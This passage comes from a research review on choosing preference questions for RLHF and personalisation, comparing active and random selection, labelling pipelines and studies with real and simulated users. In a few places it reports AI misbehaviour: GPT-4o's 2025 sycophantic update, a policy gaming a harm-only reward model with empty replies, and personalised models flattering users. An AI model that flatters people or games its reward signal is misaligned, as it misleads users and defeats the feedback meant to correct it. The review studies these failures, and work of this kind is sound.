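Oh and colleagues reported the strongest negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (April 2026). They compared random choice in online DPO with their own rule, which favours uncertain prompts and wide gaps in implied score, and gave both methods the same number of labels. They tested four models with up to seven billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions, with 10,000 examples per task. The respondents ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, to three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.

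Random choice had a higher average win rate than the selection rule in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, respondent and model in the detailed results, including all six with GPT-5 models as respondents. The selection rule had the higher rate in the other ten. On general instructions with the full GPT-5 as respondent, the policy beat its starting point in 54.7% of comparisons after randomly chosen questions and in 49.0% after questions chosen by the rule. Each average covers only three runs, so many of the smaller differences may be noise.

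The selection rule sometimes protected the policy from collapse. After Gemma-2B was trained on harmlessness with a safety reward model called Beaver, accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points on average with random choice and did not change with selection. The standard deviation across the three runs with random choice was 15.9 points, which would fit one run falling by about 28 points and the other two hardly changing. But on general instructions with DeBERTa as the respondent, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points on average with selection and gained 1.1 with random choice.

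These collapses also show how badly a simulated respondent can mislead. In one Beaver run, the replies kept getting shorter, and after 500 steps all 16 sampled replies were empty. By then, the win rate according to Beaver was above 70%. No user would prefer an empty reply, but a respondent that scores only harm may well prefer it because it can't be harmful.

Selection took 181 seconds of computing time per cycle of questions and training, about 20 times the 9 seconds needed for random choice. That is a large increase when the answers come from a model, but it matters less when they come from people. The annotators in CH-Wang and colleagues' study needed 419 seconds to compare two long responses, so a rule that saved even a few such answers per cycle would be worth the extra three minutes.

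### Why the results disagree

These experiments differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison settles the matter. The table sets out the main differences.

| Experiment | Who writes the responses | Separate reward model | Preferred pairs | Result compared with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Current policy | Yes | Reward estimates disagree most | Better |
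| Liu and colleagues | Current policy | Yes | A likely good response and an uncertain opponent | A half to a fifth of the answers |
| Lin and colleagues | Current policy | No | Unlike earlier questions | Usually better, sometimes similar |
| Melikidze and colleagues, InfoMax | 30 other models | For selection only | Least certain outcome | Worse policy |
| Melikidze and colleagues, DRTS | 30 other models | For selection only | A likely good response and a likely bad one | About a sixth of the answers |
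| Oh and colleagues | Current policy | No | Uncertain prompts, then wide implied gaps | No consistent gain |

The selection rule explains part of the disagreement. Oh and colleagues tested a variant of APL, and two earlier studies, by Liu and colleagues and by Lin and colleagues, had found APL unreliable on some models. All three groups agree that this kind of rule often fails to beat random choice.

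Rules that choose pairs on which reward estimates disagree can fail too. InfoMax is close to the rule that Asghari and colleagues used, and it produced a worse policy than random choice did. A likely reason is that uncertain pairs are suited to improving the estimates of what people want, while contrasting pairs are suited to showing the policy what to change. Under DPO, each answered pair has to serve both purposes. A reward model makes it possible to use different pairs for each. Asghari and colleagues ask about the uncertain pair, update the reward model with the answer, and then also train the policy on the best and worst of the sixteen responses. InfoMax fits this explanation only loosely, since it improved the reward model by 1.9 points more than random choice did, just under the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues require for a meaningful difference. ActiveDPO beats random choice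 without a reward model, so a reward model is not always necessary.

Different baselines also make the results look further apart than they are. Suppose asking about fresh random pairs cuts the required number of answers from 200,000 to 60,000, and choosing the pairs well cuts it again to 20,000. A paper that uses offline training as its baseline would report a tenfold gain, while one that uses fresh random pairs would report a threefold gain. Liu and colleagues use the second baseline, as do Oh and colleagues. The gains Liu and colleagues measured are a better guide to the value of selection than the tenfold figure.

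How well random choice works also depends on the pool of responses. When the responses come from 30 models of very different ability, a random pair may be far from the best available. Responses from one policy are more alike, so there may be less to gain from choosing among them. This may be why contrast helped in ActiveUltraFeedback but not in the experiments by Oh and colleagues. A policy's implied scores are also a weaker guide to real quality than a trained set of reward estimates.

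Asghari and colleagues point out that earlier studies, which reported two- to fivefold gains, used a much narrower range of prompts. With varied prompts, a system has more to learn, and random questions might leave more gaps. But SEA reduced the number of answers needed on a single summarising task, so a wide range of prompts isn't required for savings. None of these studies varied the range of prompts while keeping everything else the same.

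The choice of respondent also changes the ranking of methods, as the reversal with GPT-4o-mini showed. In most of these experiments, the model that answered the questions also judged the result or belonged to the same family as the judge. A method that learns the respondent's quirks faster would look more efficient even if people saw no improvement.

Model size probably matters less than the negative results suggest. Oh and colleagues suspect that capable models need so little steering that any reasonable question works, and the narrowing gaps in two other studies are consistent with that. However, SEA kept its advantage at 6.9 billion parameters, and Asghari and colleagues found theirs at nine billion. All of these models are small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about the largest ones.

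The number of answers may matter more. Early in training, a good question can correct a large error, whereas after thousands of answers both methods may have learned most of what they can from the respondent. Oh and colleagues report win rates at the end of training, which would not show an early advantage. A developer with a few hundred answers needs to know how the methods compare early in training.

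Overall, the experiments support choosing questions with a separate set of reward estimates and give little reason to use the policy's own implied scores. The size of the saving in answers is uncertain. A two- to fivefold saving is plausible for a method like SEA on a narrow task, but nobody has independently confirmed a larger one for varied prompts.

### Choosing questions within a fixed pool

Some developers can ask new questions but cannot safely produce new behaviour for people to judge. For example, a robot that tries unfamiliar movements may damage something. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chooses questions from a fixed collection of recorded movements. People still answer during learning, and each answer affects the next question.

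The method trains several reward models on the answers so far and uses each to estimate the value of every recording, meaning the total reward it should lead to. It then looks for the two recordings whose difference in value varies most between models. Suppose one model gives the recordings values of 8 and 3, and another gives them 5 and 6. The first model puts the first recording ahead by 5 and the second puts it behind by 1. These differences are 6 points apart, so the answer will be informative. If one model instead gave values of 8 and 6 and the other gave 5 and 3, both would put the first recording ahead by 2. The models would still differ on the value of each recording, but a comparison could not show which model is right.

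Using values instead of immediate rewards keeps the method from choosing questions about details that do not affect good behaviour. The reward estimate for dropping an object in a far corner might be very uncertain, but an answer about it is useless if no sensible policy ever goes there. Most of the rules above are instead designed to improve the reward estimates in general.

After the questions are answered, the policy learns from the same recordings. The method gives less weight to distant future rewards where the value estimates vary most, to guard against rewards that the model has overestimated. Yang and colleagues report strong results with as few as ten questions on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

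Ten answers carry at most ten bits, so most of the information in the policy must come from elsewhere. The recordings already contain useful movements, and the answers only need to show which of them serve the task. The result suggests that very few answers can be enough when the recordings are good and there are few possible goals. The answers do not help if the recordings contain nothing the person would like, which is the coverage problem again.

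### Letting the model answer the easy questions

Another way to use fewer human answers is to let the model label the pairs it is confident about. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics and physics problems. The model solves each problem several times, and the method counts how often each final answer appears. A solution with the most common answer becomes the preferred response, and one with the least common answer becomes the rejected response. The pair is probably right if nine out of ten attempts give the same answer, but it may well be wrong if only three do.

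The method sends the least consistent cases to an oracle, a respondent whose labels it treats as correct. It also sends some of the most consistent cases, because a model can make the same mistake every time. It chooses those whose problems the model represents most differently from problems on which the oracle has already confirmed the model's choice. The remaining consistent pairs go straight into training. Problems that the model solved correctly also serve as examples for writing new problems of similar difficulty.

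CoAct raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 23.5% to 43.6% after four rounds. Accuracy reached 34.6% when the problems sent to the oracle were chosen at random and the model supplied no labels, and 39.4% with the best other selection method. That method combines uncertainty about what to write with the model's confidence in its preference, so it appears to be close to the rule that Oh and colleagues found no better than random, yet here it beat random choice by about five points. A model that fails three quarters of the problems has more to learn from well-chosen questions than a chat model that needs only small adjustments. On harder competition problems, however, all the selection methods were at or slightly below random choice after the first round, and CoAct was three points behind.

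Xu and colleagues also prove a condition for when the model's own labels help. If the oracle supplies N correct labels and the model supplies M labels with an error rate of ε, then adding the model's labels divides the policy's shortfall by at least

√(1 + M × (1 − 2ε)² / N)

With 500 labels from the oracle and 4,500 from the model, the shortfall shrinks by a factor of 2.6 if 10% of the model's labels are wrong, but by a factor of only 1.2 if 40% are. The proof assumes that the errors are random, so it does not apply if the model's labels are consistently biased.

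This approach suits mathematics because the most common answer is often the correct one. For personal preferences, a model's consistency is not evidence of what someone likes, since it may write ten formal replies out of ten to a person who wants casual ones. The model can safely label a pair only when the same person's earlier answers already predict the choice.

### Respondents that never tire or change their minds

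A simulated respondent answers the last question as carefully as the first. This assumption may matter more with active selection, because it picks questions whose answers are hard for the system to predict, and some of these will also be hard for people. Suppose people answer random questions with an error rate of 20% and selected ones with an error rate of 30%. The most information that one answer can convey falls from 0.28 to 0.12 bits, so a rule that halved the number of questions in a simulation would not reduce the number that people have to answer.

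On most Atari games in the 2017 experiments, human answers did about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often did only as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues suggested that errors, disagreements between annotators and an uneven pace of labelling could all be responsible. Comparing two long texts is probably more tiring than watching two short clips, which takes a few seconds.

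Simulations cannot reveal the problem that arises when people change their minds. Once an active method has settled a question, it uses its remaining questions on other subjects. If someone liked detailed replies in the first session but wants short ones in the third, the reward estimates may all still rank detailed replies higher, so the method does not ask again. Random selection would return to the subject now and then. A developer can get the same protection by reserving a few questions for pairs that the method treats as settled and by repeating some earlier questions.

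Simulated respondents are also always available. At 64 answers per update, the 20,000 answers that Asghari and colleagues needed make about 312 batches, and each must finish before the next begins. If 64 people answered each batch at once and each spent 419 seconds, answering alone would take about 36 hours. With the weekly deliveries that Lambert describes for commercial contracts, it would take six years. Larger batches would shorten the schedule, but the later questions in each batch would depend on older information.

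Finally, each of these simulations has one respondent with one set of standards. Even if a method efficiently learns the preferences of Gemini's reward model from 20,000 answers, it may not be able to learn one person's preferences from ten answers.

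## Records of language models trained on live human labels

Several developers have described what happened when they trained language models in stages on answers from people, who, unlike simulated respondents, sometimes misread instructions or look for shortcuts. These projects used between 5,000 and 1.4 million answers pooled from many labellers, so their results apply only loosely to a developer who can collect just a few hundred.

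### Labelling while the model trains

An early OpenAI project came closest to questioning people continuously. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2 for four tasks. Two involved continuing a passage from a book, one in a cheerful style and the other with vivid physical detail. The other two were summarising news articles and Reddit posts. Labellers from Scale AI, a data-labelling company, picked the best of four responses to each prompt, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more responses.

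In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the responses, while in the online version the current policy wrote them during training. The online system refitted the reward model 19 times, kept at least 1,000 questions waiting with the labellers, and paused whenever answers fell behind schedule. With a budget of 60,000 answers, up to about 3,200 arrived between refits, so even this system did not adapt to each answer as it came in.

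With 5,000 answers each, the online and offline versions did about equally well on style. Labellers preferred the online policy's text 50% of the time for cheerfulness and 52% for description. On summaries, with 60,000 answers each, the online policy won 64% of comparisons for Reddit posts (71% according to the paper's introduction) and 65% for news. A plausible explanation is coverage, meaning how often the starting model's samples include good text. GPT-2 probably writes a cheerful sentence fairly often by chance, but only six of the 30 summaries the researchers checked from each dataset were accurate. Labellers comparing the starting model's summaries would therefore rarely see a good one.

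These results are noisy, because training several policies on separate human answers was too expensive. On Reddit posts, the policy trained on 60,000 answers beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. The extra answers probably did not make the policy worse, so a ten-point departure from an even split can apparently arise by chance. The online lead of about 15 points on two separate tasks is therefore only suggestive.

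### Shortcuts and late checks

The summarising policies learned mainly to copy. The online policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit and 84% for news, and they liked a program that took only the first three sentences even better. Copying kept the summaries accurate in 26 of 30 cases for Reddit posts and 29 of 30 for news. The researchers had wanted a different kind of summary, but they had not told the labellers to penalise copying. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy.

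The live setting made this hard to catch. Scale mixed test questions with known answers into the work, but these used responses from the starting model, so they looked less like the real questions as the policy changed. By the time Scale identified a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. A fault in any part of the system also stopped everything else, and the researchers often had to switch to offline training to find it.

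A coding error that went unnoticed overnight reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty for drift, so training pushed the policy towards the text labellers rated lowest while keeping it fluent. Labellers had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, and by morning the policy produced only such text. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving every labeller a way to stop the training.

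Quality control also requires answers that the published totals leave out. Scale had people answer test questions and discarded the work of those who failed. In a short training run, these extra answers could easily outnumber those used for training, which matters a lot to a developer with a small budget.

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that batches were the right compromise. Their experiment may make collecting answers in advance look worse than it is. They had expected live labelling to be essential, so they required the same fast turnaround for the offline answers, and the offline policy did not benefit from slower, more careful checking.

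### Large batches and closer contact

Several of the same researchers tried that next in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). They collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts in large batches and retrained on all the answers so far. They call this "offline", but some of the later summaries came from newly trained policies, so it is closer to the periodic rounds described earlier. About 23% of the comparisons used to train the final reward model included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

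The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and used their disagreements to write the instructions. New labellers received paid training and sometimes saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. During the project, labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room or at office hours. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's tasks came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labellers and discuss the differences with them.

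Agreement improved, but the raw percentages are not comparable because guessing matches another person's choice more often with two options than with four. The table therefore also gives agreement rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. The figures for Ziegler and colleagues are for Reddit posts. Their paper gives the rate of agreement between labellers and researchers as 46% in the text but 38% in an appendix.

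| | Ziegler and colleagues, best of four | Stiennon and colleagues, better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Labeller and researcher | 38% or 46% | 77% |
| Two researchers | 61% | 73% |
| Labeller and researcher, rescaled | 0.17 or 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Two researchers, rescaled | 0.48 | 0.46 |

On this rough scale, the researchers agreed with each other about equally well in both projects, which suggests that the second task was no easier. But the labellers went from far below the researchers' level to about matching it. The 77% comes from summaries by a starting model. Across all the training data, Stiennon and colleagues estimate 73%.

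The researchers usually collected only one answer per question. Taking the majority of three labellers would have raised agreement with the researchers' own choices from 72% to 77%, but would have required three times as many answers. If the researchers' choices are treated as correct and labelling errors are independent, the earlier formula supports collecting single answers, because three answers to different questions provide up to 0.43 bits in total, while one majority verdict provides up to 0.22.

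The new policies wrote much better summaries. People preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after an adjustment for length. It is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from using batches, because the model was also almost nine times as large as GPT-2, the labellers were better trained, and the researchers had changed the question format and the training method.

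More answers of the same kind improved the reward model only modestly. Each doubling added about 1.1 percentage points to its accuracy, so going from 8,000 answers to 64,000 added just over three points.

### Weekly rounds

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a faster cycle at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with models of 52 billion parameters and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. The project collected helpfulness data in three stages:

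- 44,000 comparisons of replies from a starting model
- 52,000 comparisons of replies that an early reward model had picked, usually as the best of 16
- 22,000 comparisons of replies from policies that the researchers replaced about once a week for five weeks

Each week they added the new answers to the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They expected reinforcement learning to make the replies less varied, so they gave the crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

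Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies to earlier ones, but the later policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To control for these differences, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with identical settings, one on the 44,000 comparisons from the first stage and the other on about 15,000 from each stage. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

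This is good evidence that answers about better replies are more useful for training. It is weaker evidence for weekly questioning, since only a third of the second dataset came from the weekly stage and another third came from picking the best of many replies. The two datasets contributed the same number of answers to training, but the second took more answers to produce, because earlier answers had trained the models that wrote or picked its better replies. The project gathered about 118,000 helpfulness answers in all, and a developer limited to 44,000 could not have produced the second dataset. Ziegler and colleagues' experiment is the more relevant comparison, despite its noise, because both sides began with no answers and had the same total budget.

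The group of crowdworkers also changed during the project. Bai and colleagues think its quality probably improved, so the weekly answers may have been better for reasons unrelated to their timing. In a sample from the first two stages, crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, or 0.26 on the rescaled measure. That is close to the level of Ziegler and colleagues' labellers. Bai and colleagues' training still produced a much more helpful assistant, so answers with low agreement can evidently be useful when there are tens of thousands of them.

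People's later answers were also harder to predict. The final reward model picked the reply that people preferred in 74% of test comparisons from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the weekly stage. As replies improve, the differences between them become subtler and may be hard to learn from a small batch of answers.

Meta used weekly batches on a far larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 human comparisons and five successive versions of the chat model trained on them. Annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between replies from two versions of the model. Meta's researchers thought it important to collect answers about the latest model before each round of training, because the reward model could otherwise become outdated quickly. They cite earlier research for this and do not report how a policy trained with an outdated reward model would have performed. Older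 answers remained useful, and adding public datasets about other models' replies did no visible harm.

Training only on the newest responses caused a different problem. Each version up to the third learned from the best responses of the version just before it, and the third was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta's researchers then included the best responses from all earlier versions. They report that this solved the problem but give no figures.

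### Batches on a small budget

In a weekly cycle, all the questions in a batch depend on what the developer knew the week before. Bai and colleagues collected about 4,400 answers a week in the last stage, and none of them could influence that week's policy. Question-by-question interaction would use each answer to choose the next question. The simulations suggest that this can reduce the number of answers needed, but in them every answer is usable as soon as it arrives.

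Suppose a developer can collect 500 answers and the labellers misunderstand what "helpful" means. If the developer starts with a batch of 50 and answers the same questions personally, the misunderstanding spoils at most 50 answers. An agreement rate from 50 questions is imprecise, but reading the disagreements can show what to change in the instructions. In the summarising project, researchers agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on the difficulty, and on about 95% after discussing them. With live updates, the mistaken answers would already have changed the policy that generated the next questions. The developer could delete the answers and retrain, but some of the later questions would have been badly chosen.

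Collecting answers in batches also lets developers use the same answers for both training and evaluation. Meta showed annotators replies from both the new model and the previous one, then used their answers to train the next reward model and to check whether the new model was better.

Labellers' standards can shift between batches. When Ziegler and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 10 in an earlier version of their experiment, the ratings drifted as labellers got used to the changing policy. Stiennon and colleagues checked for such drift by including comparisons between a starting model's summary and a human-written one in most batches. The preference rate stayed roughly constant, so they could be fairly confident that later changes came from the policies. A developer with 500 answers could reserve 20 or 30 for a similar rough check.

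Nobody has established how many rounds are best. The theoretical result that two rounds can suffice depends on a specially constructed set of questions that none of these developers used. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of training agents to build towers in a virtual world. The first round used 55,000 recorded interactions, and the researchers did not settle how best to alternate training with human feedback. The weekly deliveries that Lambert describes suggest that commercial developers still work in batches.

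### Plentiful feedback from users

A chatbot's users can supply far more feedback than paid labellers, at almost no cost. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it within days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

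*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an OpenAI model update that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI says that such ratings can favour agreeable replies. Its early assessment was that this and other changes, including ones to memory and the freshness of the data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI does not say how many ratings it used or how the update would have behaved without them, so it is unknown how much the ratings contributed to the flattery.

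These data were excellent by the standards of the coverage theorems, since real users were rating replies to their own requests. But good coverage doesn't correct a bias that many respondents share. Suppose flattery raises a reply's approval rate by five percentage points more than it should. Random error is about ten points either way with 100 ratings, which could hide the bias, but only about a tenth of a point with a million, so the system learns the bias almost perfectly.

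The ratings also came too soon to reflect the effects of flattery over time. A user may enjoy praise for a business plan today and regret it a month later, but an immediate rating records only the enjoyment. OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. But the trial, like the ratings, relied on immediate reactions, so it was likely to miss the same fault. Ziegler and colleagues had this problem in 2019, when labellers from the same company both trained the summarising policies and judged them better than human writers. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because users liked it. A developer with few answers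 has even more reason to keep some of them for a separate check, either by people who did not supply the training answers or by the same people after they have used the model for a while.

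## Studies that put a few questions to real people

Few researchers have tested with real people how much a system can learn about one person from ten or twenty answers or a few minutes of questions. Most of their samples are small.

### Questions written by a language model

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave 388 people five minutes each to convey their preferences to GPT-4, which then predicted how each person would judge new cases. The experiment covered three subjects: which online articles people would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses.

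Each participant used one method. Some wrote a paragraph about their preferences. Others answered questions that GPT-4 wrote one at a time, based on their earlier answers. Depending on the group, GPT-4 invented specific cases to judge, asked yes-or-no questions about general preferences, or asked open questions, for example about hobbies and what made them appealing. For articles, two more groups labelled real news items, either picked at random or spread over 15 clusters for variety. Between 19 and 31 people used each method for each subject.

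The main score was the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual judgement. If it put the chance of a "yes" at 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. GPT-4's yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs on all three subjects, although the difference was not statistically significant for stealing bread. Its other two kinds of question had mixed results against paragraphs. For articles, GPT-4's questions, especially the open ones, did significantly better than labelling news items. A measure of how well GPT-4 separated "yes" cases from "no" cases showed the same trends, but the differences were smaller and noisier.

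People generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a paragraph. They also overestimated how much their paragraphs covered. On a seven-point scale, they rated the coverage of their reading interests at 5.3 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Participants reported that GPT-4's questions raised points they had not considered, more so for bread and email addresses than for articles.

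The experiment does not show that the questions had to be written live, because no group answered a fixed list that GPT-4 had written in advance. The labelling groups do not test adaptive selection either, because neither way of picking news items used the person's earlier answers. Participants could also look back at their earlier answers while judging the test cases, which may have made their judgments seem more predictable.

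An even smaller study also found that people have wishes they do not volunteer. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people AI-generated interfaces, such as a budget planner, and asked what they would change. The participants made 332 requests, and some said they would not normally have thought of changing an interface that looked finished. In a follow-up with 12 people, reactions to being asked differed more between people than between tasks, so one style of questioning may not suit everyone. Whether people held these preferences before being asked is a separate question.

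### Informative questions that people cannot answer

A question can be very informative in theory but too hard for a person to answer reliably. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a household robot learning how fast to move, with any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. If a person correctly chose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, the answer would rule out half the possible speeds. But few people could see the difference, so the answer would be close to a guess.

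At the time, a popular method called volume removal chose questions by how many possible preferences the answer was expected to rule out. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question that shows the same movement twice gets the best possible score under volume removal, because the method does not distinguish an unpredictable answer from an informative one. They instead used information gain, which subtracts the person's own uncertainty, as described earlier.

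One study compared information-gain questions with questions from another method, using 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object into baskets, and 12 people on a real robot. For each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. In the simulated tasks, they were also significantly less likely to say that they could not tell the options apart. At the end of those two tasks, participants watched the behaviour learned from each set of answers and significantly preferred the one based on information gain.

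This is direct evidence that the choice of questions matters at a budget of 15 answers. However, both methods chose questions live, and no participants answered randomly chosen questions. In the paper's simulations, random questions led to only slightly more wrong answers than information gain did, so the human result may be largely due to volume removal performing poorly. Participants also ranked the relevant features first, to encourage consistent answers, and ordinary users who had not done so might answer less reliably.

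Bıyık and colleagues also worked out when to stop asking questions. The developer sets the minimum number of bits of information each question must yield to be worth asking, and the system stops when no remaining question meets its minimum. If the minimum is 0.1 bits for every question and the best one left would yield 0.08, the session ends. They tested this rule only in simulation, and the developer still has to decide how much information justifies trying a person's patience with another question.

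### Fifteen answers on top of other people's data

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use other people's data to reduce the number of questions a new user has to answer. Their method learns a handful of basic scores from many users' choices. These scores may correspond to qualities such as brevity or formality. The method then needs the new user's answers only to determine how much weight to give each score.

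In the test with real people, 28 volunteers each compared 30 pairs of replies. The system learned each volunteer's weights from their first 15 answers. In the last 15 pairs, one reply was GPT-4o's ordinary answer and the other was a version adapted to the volunteer. Volunteers preferred the adapted version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. The basic scores were learned entirely from language models simulating users with traits such as a taste for short replies, so they were of some use for real people too.

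If the 420 test comparisons had been independent, the interval would have run from about 62% to 72%. The actual interval is wider, which suggests that the adaptation worked much better for some volunteers than for others. The volunteers never saw a reply adapted to average tastes, so it is unclear how much of the 17-point lead over an even split came from each volunteer's own 15 answers.

The results for other numbers of answers come from simulated users. One test used language models to simulate participants in PRISM, a dataset of chatbot ratings from 1,500 people. Personalised replies won 76.7% of comparisons with ordinary replies after five answers and 80.2% after ten. Replies based on instructions that the participants had written for a chatbot won 61.9%. A single reward model for everyone also did well, and personalisation improved on its win rate by around 10%. In another simulated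 test, 15 questions chosen for their uncertainty worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises this approach for reducing each person to a single set of weights with no measure of confidence. Shenfeld and colleagues do track uncertainty while choosing questions, but the criticism applies to how they then use the weights. A system should probably adapt its replies more cautiously after five answers than after fifty.

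### Stored answers, two years later

The largest test with real people is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which brought back 530 of the PRISM participants, from 52 countries, about two years after they rated chatbot replies. Each participant talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which. They did this four times: on any subject, on something important to them, on something controversial, and on their emotional wellbeing. The experiment took 52 minutes on average.

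Three of the models were versions of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. The generic version was not trained on PRISM data. The pooled version was trained with DPO on the ratings of all PRISM participants. The individual version was trained on the same ratings and also learned ten vectors for each person, which it processed as if they were words placed before the prompt. The fourth model received a written description of the person, either basic demographic facts or a profile that GPT-4o had written from the person's PRISM data. Half of the participants had an eight-billion-parameter version of this model, and half had a larger one.

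| Model | Chosen as the best first reply | Rating after the conversation, compared with generic (0–100 scale) | Hypothetical weekly price, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted with a description | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first-reply figures imply that people choosing between only the individual and pooled models would have split about 53 to 47. That difference was on the border of statistical significance. When participants ranked the models after the conversations, the two did not differ significantly, although the 1.5-point gap in ratings was significant. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on a varied group of people, and little from adapting to the individual.

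In the same terms, the individual model would beat the generic one 59% of the time, and the pooled model would beat it 56%. This gain of about three points is much smaller than the one Shenfeld and colleagues measured with simulated PRISM users. The training methods also differed, so the use of real people may not explain the smaller gain.

Kirk and colleagues tested stored answers rather than live questions, so nothing participants said in the new experiment changed the models. The old data contain about 46 ratings per person, and nobody had chosen the rated replies for what they would reveal about that person. The replies came from 2023 chatbots instructed to stay under 50 words. Well-chosen questions about a current model's replies might reveal more, so the small margin is not evidence against live questioning.

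The age of the answers may not matter much. When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But someone can keep the same general wishes and still judge a particular reply differently. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the margin is also small because people with different tastes often ask about different things, so a pooled model can learn which kind of reply suits each kind of request without data on who is asking.

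Participants preferred the trained models partly because they wrote longer replies. The trained models' first replies were on average 71 characters longer than those of the other two models, and each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjusting for length, the individual model still had a significant advantage over the generic one, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. The prompted model wrote the shortest replies, which largely explains its poor results. Small models and simple prompts may also have contributed.

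The trained models also flattered people more and acted more like a friend, based on a language model's scoring of the conversations. Participants tended to rate replies with these traits higher, even after adjusting for length. Like OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings, these ratings measure immediate approval, which may not reflect what serves people over time.

Participants liked the idea of being asked about their preferences. They rated six ways of personalising a chatbot for usefulness, comfort and control. Methods that use explicit judgements or stated preferences averaged 74.2 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history, demographics or physiological responses averaged 52.5. These participants had volunteered for a second long study about rating chatbots, so they may mind questions less than most people. The survey also measured only their general attitude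 to being asked, so it doesn't show how patient they would be after twenty questions.

### Simulated users against the people they imitate

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. It received the person's demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and how an AI should behave. In one version, the simulated user read the real person's four conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models and then ranked them.

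To see how much agreement was realistic, the researchers checked how consistent each person's own answers were. Participants had both rated and ranked the same four conversations, so the researchers could compare the ranking implied by the ratings with the explicit one. The table uses Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

| Compared with the person's ranking | Same favourite | Kendall's tau |
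|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 25% | 0 |
| Simulated user after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Simulated user after reading the person's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

Even within one sitting, people's ratings and rankings pointed to different favourites in almost a third of cases. When simulated users named a person's favourite, those that read the real conversations closed about a third of the gap between chance and the person's own consistency, and those that held their own conversations closed about a sixth.

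The averages were much more accurate. Across all participants, the four models' estimated strengths correlated at 0.98 or above between simulated and real users. But the simulated users who read the real conversations rated the pooled model above the individual one, while real users slightly favoured the individual one, and this is the comparison that matters most for personalisation. Such simulations can identify a clearly better method, but they are unreliable for judging small differences or predicting what one person wants.

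Simulated users who held their own conversations favored the model listed first. They ranked it best 44.9% of the time and the last of the four models best 7.2% of the time, although the order was random. Real people ranked the model in each position best between 23.2% and 28.6% of the time. The simulated users also resembled one another far more than the real people did, which could make a population look easier to learn than it is.

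These results concern GPT-4o with a short personal profile, and newer methods may imitate people better. Most of the experiments on choosing questions used reward models in place of people, and Kirk and colleagues did not test reward models in that role. How well simulated answers match human ones also depends on the subject. When Li and colleagues had GPT-4 play invented people, the ranking of questioning methods generally matched the human results for articles and email addresses, but not for the ethics of stealing bread.

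### Letting people correct the system

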